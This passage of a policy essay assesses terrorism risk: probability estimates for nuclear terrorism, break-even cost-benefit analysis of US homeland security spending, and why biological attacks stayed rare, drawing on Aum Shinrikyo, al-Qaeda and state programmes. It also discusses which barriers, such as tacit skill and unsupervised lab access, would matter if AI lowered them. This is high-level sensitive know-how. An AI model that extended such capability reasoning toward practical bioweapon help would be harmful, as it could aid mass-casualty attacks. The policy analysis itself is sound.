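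Assigning even odds to each step also gives a result that depends on how many steps the path is divided into. Mueller acknowledged that he had bundled several tasks together and could have made a longer list. If he had split every step in two and kept the even odds, the result would have been about one in a trillion. With five broad steps it would have been 1 in 32, even though the terrorists' task would be the same. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose work Mueller draws on, considered ten steps with an 80% chance at each and got about 11%. Jenkins considered three at even odds and got 12.5%.

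Mueller treated the steps as effectively independent. He allowed that there might be some links between them, but said that even a thousandfold correction to his one-in-3.5-billion figure would leave odds of one in 3.5 million. Links can raise the odds by more than that. If one group in a hundred is so rich, disciplined and well connected that it has a 95% chance at every step, and the other ninety-nine have a 50% chance, the average chance at each step across all groups is still about 50%. But a group picked at random now has about a 1 in 280 chance of exploding a bomb, nearly 4,000 times the one-in-a-million chance it would have with 50% at each of Mueller's twenty steps. Almost all of the risk comes from the one capable group. The example doesn't show that such a group exists. Aum Shinrikyo had a chemical weapons factory and perhaps a billion dollars, and it failed with anthrax.

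A group might also get a second try at each step. With even odds on each try, it would have a 75% chance of passing any one step and about a 1 in 315 chance of passing all twenty. This overstates the group's chances, because some failures, such as an arrest, end the project. Mueller added that the police learn from every foiled plot which gaps to close.

Other routes to a bomb change the result less. A state could give terrorists a finished weapon, which would remove most of the steps, but its leaders would have to trust them with it and hope that nobody traced it. Bunn's inputs are consistent with Mueller's view here, since supply by a state accounts for only a twentieth of the chance that terrorists obtain a weapon or material.

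### What the other side replied

Allison accused Mueller of misunderstanding risk assessment. He wrote that a group would complete some of the twenty steps before it went after the uranium, so by then its chance of success at those steps is 100%. But groups that fail at the early steps never make an attempt, so the estimated number of attempts should fall accordingly. Allison also called some steps unnecessary, such as having a skilled team waiting in the target country. If each step has even odds, removing five raises the chance of success to about 1 in 33,000, still very far from Allison's own "more likely than not".

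His evidence that particular steps are easier than Mueller supposed weakens Mueller's argument more. In each of 18 documented trafficking cases involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium, nobody had reported the material missing before police seized it. Several of Mueller's steps assume pursuit, rewards or alerted police, which thieves would not face if the theft went unreported. American authorities estimated that about 275 tons of cocaine a year reached Mexico on its way north and that they seized about 36 tons, or 13%. At Senator Joe Biden's request, American weapons laboratories built a simple bomb mechanism from parts anyone could buy. But the laboratories employ weapon designers, and cocaine smugglers have established routes and can afford to lose a shipment.

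Obtaining the uranium remains the main obstacle to building a bomb. Allison reports Mueller's count that known thefts over ten years totaled less than 16 pounds, far too little for a bomb. Police in Moldova seized 4.4 grams of uranium in 2011, though according to Bunn, in *Beyond Crises*, the smugglers claimed to have nine kilograms and apparently had a real buyer, who escaped.

Levi distrusted calculations of this kind altogether and called nuclear terrorism a "genuine possibility". Lewis noted in *More Nuclear Terrorism* that Levi and Allison, in a debate about the probability of an attack, had both said that the exact probability hardly mattered. Allison wrote in 2009 that the difference between 1% and 20% was "relatively insignificant" given the consequences. With Bunn's $4 trillion loss, those figures imply expected losses of $40 billion and $800 billion. The difference is unimportant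 for a cheap measure such as locking up uranium, which Mueller also supports, but it matters for expensive measures, whose costs and benefits he and the engineer Mark Stewart later compared.

### Why people might overstate a threat

If Mueller and Leitenberg are right, many informed people overestimated the threat. The mental shortcuts Koblentz describes are part of the explanation. The sceptics also pointed to incentives, but the evidence for these is uneven.

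Officials expect more blame for missing a danger than for exaggerating one, and their answers under questioning fit this. In late 2001 a CIA analyst told Cheney that al-Qaeda probably had no nuclear weapon but that he could not "assure you that they don't". In 2005 Porter Goss, the CIA's director, told senators that he could not account for some Russian nuclear material and so could give no assurance about where it was. Both answers were honest, but they would have alarmed listeners. Bush gave Tenet the Presidential Medal of Freedom in December 2004, even though it was clear by then that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. Overstatement did have some consequences, however. Leitenberg documents that from 2003 intelligence agencies described foreign biological programmes much more cautiously, sometimes in terms so general that they would have applied to most of Europe.

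Agencies and contractors also gain from fear. Leitenberg predicted that people who wanted to keep biodefense budgets high would go on issuing warnings, and Mueller complained of "security entrepreneurs". Agencies and contractors did receive the money, but Lederberg and others were issuing warnings years before there was much of it. Some recipients also did not exaggerate the threat. In February 2005 Anthony Fauci, whose institute had received most of the new research money, said that pandemic influenza was a greater threat than bioterrorism. Self-interest is probably a better explanation for why the warnings continued than for why people first believed them.

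Leitenberg went further and called the exaggeration deliberate. In his 2005 monograph, he complains that D. A. Henderson's circle kept saying nobody knew where the Soviet stockpiles of germ weapons were, though American agencies had believed for over a decade that Moscow had destroyed them. But people who distrusted the agencies' judgement might have said this sincerely.

Politicians had little reason to express doubt. In their first presidential debate of 2004, Bush and John Kerry both named nuclear terrorism as the most serious threat to the country. Leitenberg reports a suggestion that terror alerts that year tracked political events, but one election is too little evidence to establish a pattern. Joseph Cirincione, replying to Mueller from the other side of the debate, agreed that reporters and experts often exaggerate dangers. He recalled being asked by the comedian Jon Stewart about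 his own part in the coverage of a "dirty bomb" scare in 2002.

Secrecy makes any of these errors harder to correct. In November 2002 the State Department's John Bolton said that Libya had an offensive biological programme that might already be able to produce small quantities of agents. Outsiders could not check this until inspectors entered Libya a year later and found no programme. Secrecy can also hide an underestimate, as it did with al-Qaeda.

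### What al-Qaeda was trying to do

The Silberman-Robb Commission, which Bush appointed to examine American intelligence on WMD, reported in March 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological programme in Afghanistan had been further along than analysts believed before the war. The 9/11 Commission had already described how Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a biology degree, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar airport. Leitenberg's view that al-Qaeda had not reached laboratory work looks too dismissive, though he may be right that it never had a dangerous strain.

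Mueller doubted that al-Qaeda had much interest in nuclear weapons. The 9/11 Commission's claim that al-Qaeda had sought them for ten years rested on a story about a purchase of fake uranium in Sudan around 1993. The source was Jamal al-Fadl, a defector who had stolen $110,000 from the group and whom the American government had paid nearly $1 million by 2001. The alleged buyer told the journalist Lawrence Wright that the purchase never happened. This is a good reason to discard the story, but it does not explain bin Laden's 1998 statement that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty, or his meeting with the Pakistani scientist Mahmood.

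Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who had led the CIA's work on al-Qaeda and WMD, set out the evidence that the threat was serious in a 2010 chronology for Harvard's Belfer Center. It traces al-Qaeda's efforts to obtain nuclear and biological weapons over more than a decade, with senior leaders closely involved. He argued that the group could have carried out small attacks with crude poisons but chose to wait for weapons that would kill on a much larger scale. If he is right, the lack of small attacks is weak evidence about its ambitions.

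Allison (2018), in an article also called *Nuclear Terrorism*, attributes the absence of attacks mainly to the campaign that killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders and destroyed its camps, leaving the survivors to spend their time hiding. This is plausible for biological weapons, since Leitenberg found no sign that the group resumed its work on them after 2001. But al-Qaeda had already had about five years in Afghanistan with little interference and had not produced a nuclear or biological weapon, and nobody can know whether it would have produced one in another five.

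Allison lost several bets with colleagues that a nuclear attack would happen by the end of 2014. He still thought his 2004 estimate was sound, and in 2018 he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or more. That date has also passed without an attack. He described the new estimate as a gut feeling and warned readers that he might have "slipped from analysis to advocacy" on this subject.

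## Whether homeland security spending passed a cost-benefit test

The likelihood of an attack matters most when the measures against it are expensive. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) asked whether the safety gained from homeland security spending was worth the money. Officials after 2001 usually discussed whether Americans were safer, which Mueller and Stewart thought was the wrong question because even one extra guard at one door makes people a little safer.

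Nobody can count the attacks that a security measure prevents. Mueller and Stewart therefore used *break-even analysis*, calculating how many attacks the new spending would have had to prevent to pay for itself. This method leaves readers to judge whether that number is believable.

### The formula and its inputs

The yearly benefit of a security measure is the product of three numbers:

benefit = (chance of a successful attack) × (loss from the attack) × (share of the risk the measure removes)

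Setting the benefit equal to the cost and rearranging gives the break-even point:

attacks a year = cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

The cost used in the test was $75 billion a year, the amount by which annual spending had risen by 2009. It consists of $50 billion in federal homeland security spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities. It excludes airport delays, spending by private companies and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, all of which would have made the increase harder to justify.

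In *Terror, Security, and Money*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) assume that the measures in place before September 11, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%. They support the 50% partly with a RAND study of shopping centres, in which the six cheapest security measures cut the risk by 70% and the other twelve by only 25% more. The 45% is a guess, but even if the new spending had removed the whole risk by itself, the number of attacks needed for it to break even would fall by only 55%.

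The loss from each attack matters much more. In the table, the last column is the cost divided by the loss per attack.

| Type of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks needed if there were no security measures | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small successful bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| Larger bombing | $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
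| London, 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | 5 in 6 years | 3 in 8 years |
| Nuclear bomb at a port | $1 trillion | 1 in 6 years | 1 in 13 years |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

Mueller and Stewart's best-known result is in the first row. It concerns attacks like the one attempted in Times Square in May 2010, when a car bomb failed to explode and a street peddler reported the smoke. They put the loss from a successful attack of that kind at about $100 million. Dividing $75 billion by $100 million × 0.45 gives 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day.

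Mueller and Stewart originally wrote that the new spending would have had to foil all 1,667 attacks. This was an overstatement, because they assumed that the spending would stop only 45% of them, or 750. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) states this correctly. It also raises the assumed loss from a Times Square bombing to $500 million, to match the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which the search for the bombers disrupted the city for days. With that loss, and with the new spending now assumed to remove 50% of the risk, the break-even point is 300 attacks a year, of which the spending must stop 150.

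That is less than a tenth of the original number, but still about three a week. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases in the twelve years after September 11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. Those terrorists killed 19 people.

### How a nuclear attack changes the answer

For a bomb at Grand Central, the spending covers its cost if the chance of such an attack would be at least 3.3% a year without any security measures. Bunn's model put the risk of a terrorist nuclear explosion somewhere in the world at 3.4% a year. Allison's "more likely than not" over ten years implies nearly 7% a year, at which the spending would return twice its cost. At Cheney's 1% it would return $22.5 billion, less than a third of its cost, and at the odds Mueller worked out in *Atomic Obsession* it would return almost nothing. People who disagree about the risk of nuclear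 terrorism can therefore use the same formula and reach opposite verdicts.

Considering one kind of attack at a time also understates the value of the spending, since a government faces all of them at once. Suppose that without any security measures there would be ten Boston-size attacks and one London-size attack every year, and another September 11 every ten years. The expected loss would be $5 billion + $5 billion + $20 billion, or $30 billion a year, and removing 45% of it would be worth $13.5 billion. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the spending pays for itself only if the yearly chance of the Grand Central bomb is at least about 2.7%.

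All of this assumes that the new spending cut the risk of a nuclear attack by as much as it cut the risk of a car bomb. That is hard to believe, given where most of the money went and how easily the port monitors could miss uranium. If the spending removed only 10% of the nuclear risk, it would be justified only if the yearly chance of the Grand Central attack were at least 15%. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is dangerously likely should spend on preventing one, instead of spending tens of billions a year on general protection. This is their best argument, because it holds even for readers who accept Allison's odds.

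### The cost of each life saved

*Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, a 2008 report by Stewart and Mueller, used a simpler test than the one they used in 2011. It divided the increase in federal homeland security spending, then $32.1 billion a year, by the number of lives the increase might have saved.

- If the spending halved the average death toll from terrorism in the United States between 1970 and 2001, which was 104 a year, it saved 52 lives a year at $617 million each.
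- If it ended such deaths altogether, it saved 104 a year at $309 million each.
- If it prevented one attack as deadly as September 11 in six years, it saved 500 a year at $64 million each.

Federal agencies usually consider a safety rule good value if it costs between $1 million and $10 million per life saved, so even the most favourable estimate for homeland security spending is more than six times the upper limit. Agencies sometimes exceed that limit. The report lists a 1989 asbestos ban at $132 million per life saved. That cost is a reason to doubt the ban, but it does not make the security spending better value.

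Some security measures also cause deaths. By one estimate, airport delays caused up to 516 more road deaths a year because people drove instead of flying. If that is right, the new measures may have saved no lives on balance, even on the report's highest estimate. By contrast, working smoke alarms in every home would save about 890 lives a year for $178 million.

The 2008 estimates leave out weapons of mass destruction, on the grounds that most work against them takes place abroad and would have gone ahead anyway. The estimates therefore test spending against bombs and hijackings, and have little bearing on the fear of such weapons that drove much of the policy.

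The result also depends on the value assigned to a life. In a summary of their 2011 book, Mueller and Stewart calculated that the full $75 billion would have to save nearly 11,500 lives a year to break even, which implies about $6.5 million per life. A study for DHS suggested doubling the value for deaths from terrorism, and a later Cato Institute calculation that used Mueller and Stewart's method set it at $15 million. At that value, the spending would have had to save 5,000 lives a year, well above the number killed on September 11.

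### Four errors

Mueller and Stewart argue that officials arrived at such sums through forms of probability neglect, and they describe four.

- **Dwelling on worst cases.** Officials talked about a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, while most of the spending dealt with much smaller attacks, such as explosions set off by amateurs.
- **Adding probabilities instead of multiplying them.** DHS often scored a target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the scores. A target with 80 and 0 would outrank one with 50 and 20, although nobody was going to attack it. Multiplying gives 0 and 1,000.
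- **Assessing relative and not absolute risk.** New York is likelier than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack. It is also likelier to suffer a tsunami, but that does not tell anyone how much to spend on tsunami defences.
- **Inflating terrorists' abilities and the importance of their targets.** A 2009 DHS plan for protecting infrastructure spent two paragraphs on the terrorists and called them "relentless", "patient" and "flexible". Four years earlier the FBI had reported that it could not find one true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country.

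Independent reviewers support much of this. In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that only DHS's risk analysis of natural disasters was adequate for making decisions. When the GAO asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it would place "significant burdens on agency resources". The National Research Council committee also criticised DHS for trusting highly uncertain numbers. Mueller and Stewart's 50% and 45% are highly uncertain too, though readers can see them and substitute their own.

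### Deterrence and the historical record

Counts of exposed plots leave out attacks that security measures deterred, so they understate what the spending achieved. Mueller and Stewart reply that a determined attacker who avoids a guarded building can easily find an unguarded one. They add that there were few plots in the first years after September 11, before most of the new measures were in place. They also doubt that officials kept many successes secret. Dana Priest of *The Washington Post* said she had asked agencies for even general descriptions of foiled plots and received none.

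Break-even analysis handles this objection better than a count of plots. Suppose security measures deterred ten attacks for every one of the 54 exposed cases, or about 50 attacks a year. To break even, the spending would have to have prevented $1.5 billion in damage per attack. But stopping a single organised group could change the result, because preventing one September 11 per decade would be worth $20 billion a year, more than a quarter of the cost. Nobody can show whether the new measures prevented such an attack.

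The formula doesn't use historical data. Mueller and Stewart turn to past attack frequencies afterwards, when they judge that hundreds of attacks a year are implausible. There is a long record of attacks with bombs and guns. Of roughly 1,250 terrorist attacks in the United States between 1970 and 2007, nine in ten killed nobody.

The same kind of record would have misled an analyst in 2000, however. Terrorism had killed an average of about ten people a year in the United States since 1970, and the September 11 attacks raised that average to 104. Mueller and Stewart cite data showing that deaths from terrorism are falling, and they answer that anyone who expects terrorists to become far more destructive should explain why. That is a fair demand about bombs, but a low past frequency is much weaker evidence about a weapon that terrorists have never used successfully.

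They also cite insurers, who in 2009 charged a median of $9,541 a year to cover a $303 million property against terrorism. That implies a chance of less than 1 in 30,000 a year. But the federal government had agreed to reinsure part of the insurers' terrorism losses, so their prices do not reflect the whole risk.

### Fear and risk aversion

Much of the damage from terrorism comes from how people react. Mueller and Stewart include some of this damage. Their $200 billion estimate for September 11 allows $20 billion for lives lost and $30 billion for physical damage, and most of the rest is lost output. They also note that fear varies from attack to attack. The gunman who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009 caused little economic disruption.

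Mueller and Stewart's figures leave out the cost of wars. If an attack provokes a war that costs $3 trillion, preventing one such attack every 40 years would cover the extra security spending. Mueller and Stewart reply that governments choose how to react. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and he won re-election the next year. After 2001 the United States paid for both the added security and the wars, so the security did not prevent the wars. Restraint is good advice for a president, but an official planning a budget cannot assume that the president will follow it.

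Risk aversion might also justify paying more than the expected loss. Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller (2011), in *Homeland security*, used utility theory, which describes how much extra people will pay to avoid a gamble, to infer officials' risk aversion from the $75 billion a year in spending. Mueller and Stewart (2014) contend that few if any other agencies are nearly as cautious, and that even the nuclear power regulator is not. They argue that officials should be roughly neutral towards risk when spending public money.

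A rough calculation supports critics of the spending. If an attack like September 11, with losses of $200 billion, would happen once a decade without any security measures, removing 45% of that risk is worth $9 billion a year. To justify spending $75 billion, officials would have to count every dollar of loss as more than eight dollars. Economists often assume that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone half as rich. In a $15 trillion economy, that assumption adds less than 1% to the weight of a $200 billion loss and about 22% to that of a $5 trillion loss. Ordinary risk aversion therefore makes little difference. The case for spending more has to rest on the value of people feeling safe. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, accept that terrorism causes unusual fear but think officials should not let emotion override analysis.

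### Losses without an upper limit

Mueller and Stewart's scale of losses stops at $5 trillion. In their book, they accept that biological weapons could in theory kill hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps millions, but they do not estimate the loss from such an attack. At $6.5 million per life, one million deaths would be a loss of $6.5 trillion, before counting any economic damage.

Civilian biodefense, the budget for this danger, cost about $6 billion a year, much less than $75 billion. If it removed 10% of the risk, it would break even at a yearly chance of about 0.9%, or one such attack in 108 years. If it removed 45%, it would break even at one attack in roughly 490 years. With ten million deaths, both break-even probabilities fall by a factor of ten. The biodefense budget is therefore much easier to justify than homeland security spending as a whole, provided that an attack on this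 scale is possible and that the money reduces the risk of one.

The threshold keeps falling as the assumed death toll rises, and the formula sets no limit on the toll. Mueller and Stewart reply that multiplying a huge loss by a tiny probability is still legitimate, and that the difficulty lies in using the result to make decisions. But the result is only as reliable as the probability estimate. The lack of an attack on that scale since 2001 provides little evidence about a probability this low, so any useful estimate has to be based on how hard it is to make and spread a weapon that could cause so many deaths.

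## Why attacks with biological weapons stayed rare

The best evidence of how hard it is to make a biological weapon comes from the few governments and groups that have tried. Shortly before the anthrax letters, Rosenau (2001) wrote in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* that only one group, Aum Shinrikyo, had ever tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Some scholars think such attempts are rare because the work takes practical skills that people acquire slowly, and even more slowly in secret. Others think they are rare because these weapons do little for most people who want to use violence. Both explanations can be true, but they have different implications if the knowledge becomes easier to get.

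### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded Aum Shinrikyo as a yoga school in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. In 1990 it spent millions of dollars running in a parliamentary election and won almost no votes. Asahara had been telling his followers how to survive the apocalypse, and after the defeat he set out to cause it.

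*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs the cult's biological attacks from interviews with members, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former Navy official who had warned about bioterrorism in the 1990s, led the study. In 1990 members drove trucks past two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill, including a member who slipped into a vat of the liquid and nearly drowned. In 1993 the cult tried to spread anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the cult's subway attack two years later.

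The cult did better with chemical weapons, though its success was limited for a rich organisation that released nerve gas on crowded trains. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the deaths from its two sarin attacks, in Matsumoto in 1994 and Tokyo in 1995, at 20. Counts of the injured in Tokyo range from about 1,000 to more than 6,000. *Chronology of Aum Shinrikyo's CBW Activities* (Ballard, Pate et al., 2005) breaks down the lower count into 54 people who were severely or critically hurt and 984 who had slight symptoms such as pinpoint pupils.

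According to Danzig, the difference arose because a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while biology requires a "hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses, but the cult was trying to grow bacteria. The chemists could also buy equipment on the open market to keep their product pure.

The cult's structure also hindered its weapons work. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reproduces the CNAS study's main observations, including that the leaders did the key work themselves. This protected the secret but shut out people with better skills. Leaders also exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. When the police arrested three of them over a fraudulent land purchase in late 1990, the cult assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police did not know about them.

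How far this case generalises is debatable. Bleek thinks Aum's bungling did as much to defeat it as the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. But he also lists several later stages at which the cult would probably have failed even if it had started with a dangerous organism, so better instructions at one stage would not have been enough. Danzig and colleagues were more worried by the cult's persistence, since its successes with sarin also came after many failures and accidents.

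Asahara decided that American officials had exaggerated the danger of germ weapons to trick groups like his into wasting time on them. Similar warnings encouraged al-Qaeda's Zawahiri to pursue such weapons.

### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda's anthrax project was smaller and shorter. Zawahiri first used Rauf Ahmad, a Pakistani government scientist who reported to him on scientific meetings in Europe. The group then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a biology graduate who worked near Kandahar in 2001 and had no known experience of weapons work. The American invasion ended the project.

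Al-Qaeda had money, a safe haven and leaders who wanted biological weapons, but it still relied on one or two scientists. It evidently found capable people hard to recruit. Its failure is weaker evidence than Aum's that the work itself is difficult, because war ended the effort before even a well-run state programme would have had enough time to succeed.

### What state programmes found difficult

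Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, and no more than ten at any one time. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Secrecy makes the count uncertain, and American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme.

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley 2012, expanded into a book in 2014) attributes the poor results largely to how programmes organised their people. Its argument starts from *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Scientists rarely write down the small adjustments that make a published method work in a particular laboratory. Some could explain these adjustments to a colleague in person, but others work by feel and could not describe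 what they do, so a newcomer has to work with them for a long time. Tacit knowledge matters more with living organisms than with most materials, because organisms change and respond to handling.

Ouagrham-Gormley drew on archives, interviews with former participants in the American and Soviet programmes, and two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan, where part of the Soviet programme had been based. She compared those two programmes with Iraq's, South Africa's and Aum's. In Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of reviews of her book, Philip Egert highlights the evidence from relocations. When the Americans and the Soviets moved weapons work between sites, they faced long delays and repeated failures even though they had all the documents. Aum had similar trouble when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

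Bad management also held back state programmes. The American programme was poorly coordinated, often reorganised and given low priority. After almost three decades it could research, produce and test biological weapons, but it had none that suited the armed forces. In the Soviet programme, rigid plans and political pressure encouraged staff to follow approved procedures and even to fake results. Iraq's government pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists. Secrecy made these problems worse by raising costs and separating people who needed to learn from one another.

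Kathleen Vogel, Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, reached similar conclusions by studying laboratories. For one case, she interviewed the New York scientists who announced in 2002 that they had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and found that they depended on skills their laboratory had built up over years. Many commentators had taken the announcement as proof that anybody could now make a virus from a published sequence. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she argues that American analysts pay attention to materials and equipment and overlook the people who use them.

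These explanations are inferred from a handful of failures. Each programme had several faults, so nobody can tell how much tacit knowledge mattered compared with bad management or leaders' lack of interest. Former participants may also prefer to blame their managers. The evidence from relocations is the most convincing, because the documents and the goal stayed the same while the people or the place changed.

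The political scientist Jacques Hymans, another contributor to the roundtable, admires the book but points out that it never defines success. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. Hymans notes that it might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city. Yet by the book's account the Soviets were still struggling to produce a proper anthrax weapon years later. Generals need a weapon that works predictably and spares their own troops, but a terrorist may not. The disappointing results of military programmes therefore make killing many people look harder than it is. But the anthrax at Sverdlovsk came from a state factory, in a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, and no terrorist group has had anything comparable.

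Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, interprets Ouagrham-Gormley as arguing that large-scale production is likely only in certain settings. Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim that a large weapon is impossible.

### Poor weapons for most purposes

In 2026 Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* summarises their view that germs make bad weapons and are also hard to produce as weapons. An attacker can't control how fast a virus spreads or where it goes. Attackers who want to protect their own side have to vaccinate it first, which is hard to hide. Bombs, guns, chemicals and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable.

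These drawbacks apply mainly to contagious diseases. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so an attacker can choose the place and roughly the time. Attackers' lack of skill and access is therefore probably a bigger reason than the weapon's unpredictability that no similar attack has followed the 2001 letters.

Egert gives the example of the Mosul Dam in Iraq, which Islamic State seized in August 2014. Blowing it up with a few thousand dollars' worth of explosives might have drowned half a million people, so the group had no reason to spend years on a biological weapon that might not work. But it did not destroy the dam. The flood would have hit Mosul, a city it governed, and a group that wants to rule people has good reason not to kill them indiscriminately. Jenkins had made much the same argument about terrorists in general before 2001.

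Cross and Carus apply the motive explanation to governments. They find only one large-scale use of biological weapons, by Japan against China during the Second World War. They argue that most countries gave up these weapons because they saw little use for them, which made it easy to sign a treaty banning them. They criticise the idea that advances in technology drive countries to acquire weapons, since biology has advanced enormously while the number of state programmes has fallen.

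Lack of use is weak evidence that a weapon is useless, though. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet nine countries still keep them. The Soviet Union also maintained its biological weapons programme for more than six decades. Cross and Carus attribute the large state programmes mainly to bureaucratic interests and fear of enemies. That is plausible, but it means a government can want such weapons without a clear military use for them.

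They think that, among non-state groups, only an apocalyptic one is likely to want a pandemic, and they report that exhaustive searches have found no such group today. But such searches could miss one, since anyone looking for dangerous cults in 1987 would probably have passed over Aum. According to a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, the Japanese police could not prosecute Aum even when they had evidence that it was making chemical weapons, because no law banned the manufacture of poison gas.

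### How many people could do it

Olvera asked two experts how many Americans have the skills and facilities to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND started with university biology departments. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, also included industry and technicians. Each then excluded people who lacked something essential.

| | Sharkey | Montague |
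| --- | --- | --- |
| People considered | about 100,000 | 400,000–700,000 |
| Share with the skills | 75% know the basic techniques, and a third of those with equipment could work out the rest | 10% |
| Share with the right equipment | 20–30% | 10% |
| Share who could work unsupervised for long enough | not counted | 1% |
| Result | 6,000–10,000 | 40–70 |

Sharkey thought that adding the private sector might raise his figure by half or even triple it. Multiplying his percentages actually gives 5,000 to 7,500, but that discrepancy is small compared with a gap of more than a hundredfold.

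Most of the gap comes from Montague's assumption that only one person in 100 could use a laboratory unsupervised for the hundreds of days the project would take. Applying the same assumption to Sharkey's 6,000–10,000 would reduce it to 60–100. Olvera reports that the two experts disagreed about whether anyone would notice a person working at night and about how difficult one late step is.

The anthrax letters are relevant to whether night work would expose an attacker. If the FBI was right about Bruce Ivins, he prepared the material in a military laboratory where he had legitimate access. Investigators later pointed to the unusual number of evenings he had spent there alone that autumn, but those evenings did not expose him at the time. However, he already had the organism and needed weeks, while the project Montague was considering would have taken several hundred days.

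Montague's figure has the same weakness as Mueller's twenty steps. It treats the conditions as independent, but people with rare skills tend to work in well-equipped laboratories. If everyone with the knowledge also had the equipment, his estimate would rise tenfold, to between 400 and 700.

Olvera uses the higher estimate as a rough guide. Both estimates count people with the ability to carry out an attack, and almost none of them would want to. If one in 10,000 wanted to, Sharkey's group would contain about one such person and Montague's probably none. Nobody has measured that fraction. Ivins is the only American scientist whom investigators have blamed for such an attack.

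### If the knowledge becomes easier to get

The argument against relying on these barriers is that they are getting lower. Companies now sell made-to-order DNA and standard kits for many laboratory procedures. News emerged in 2017 that a small team under David Evans at the University of Alberta had reconstructed horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. A World Health Organization committee reported that the work had not required exceptional skill, money or time.

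Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades, so what seemed ordinary to him might not be to a beginner. The horsepox synthesis shows that a few specialists can now do cheaply what once needed a large programme or was impossible, but it is much weaker evidence about what novices can do. Still, the number of specialists grows every year, and even the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which has long criticised exaggerated warnings, accepts that advances in biology may gradually bring such weapons closer to terrorists' reach.

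Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable on Ouagrham-Gormley's book, asked whether its conclusions would hold for gene-editing tools invented as Ouagrham-Gormley was finishing it. In 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND went further and challenged the book directly. They argued that analysts have overrated tacit knowledge, because people can put much of it into words and a determined amateur can learn it.

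If skill is the main barrier, better written information should change little by itself, since a lack of reading was not why Aum's leaders failed. A substitute for practice would matter more, such as an adviser who can spot a mistake as it happens or a machine that does the handling. People who already have part of the training, as Endo did, would benefit first. Trials of AI assistance since 2023 have begun to measure this.

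The programmes Ouagrham-Gormley studied failed partly because many people had to cooperate while hiding what they were doing. A tool that lets one skilled person do the work of ten removes that problem even if it teaches nobody anything, so on this view automation matters more than information.

If biological attacks are rare mainly because few people want to carry them out, making the knowledge easier to get should not lead to many more attempts. Olvera adds that AI also helps people plan bombings, chemical attacks and cyberattacks, so it gives biological weapons no advantage over others. But this does not reduce the danger from the few people who do want a pandemic. She also lists ways motives could change, including economic upheaval that leaves more people wanting revenge.

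Suppose that two groups a decade try to kill thousands of people with a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds in a given decade is about 2%. If new tools raise each group's chance to 10%, the total rises to 19%, even though no more groups are trying. If the difficulty had also been deterring others, and four more groups now try, the total rises to 47%. Difficulty probably does deter groups, since it is one reason to choose a bomb instead. The lack of motive is therefore partly a result of the difficulty, and some of the protection it seems to offer would disappear along with the technical barriers.

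The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, expects that controlling knowledge of biological weapons will be hard. It wants more work on making the weapons unattractive to governments, which have trade, alliances and reputations to lose. Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, cared about none of these, but fear of a police raid still made him shut down his biological work for more than a year.

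## High-containment laboratories as a new source of risk after 2001

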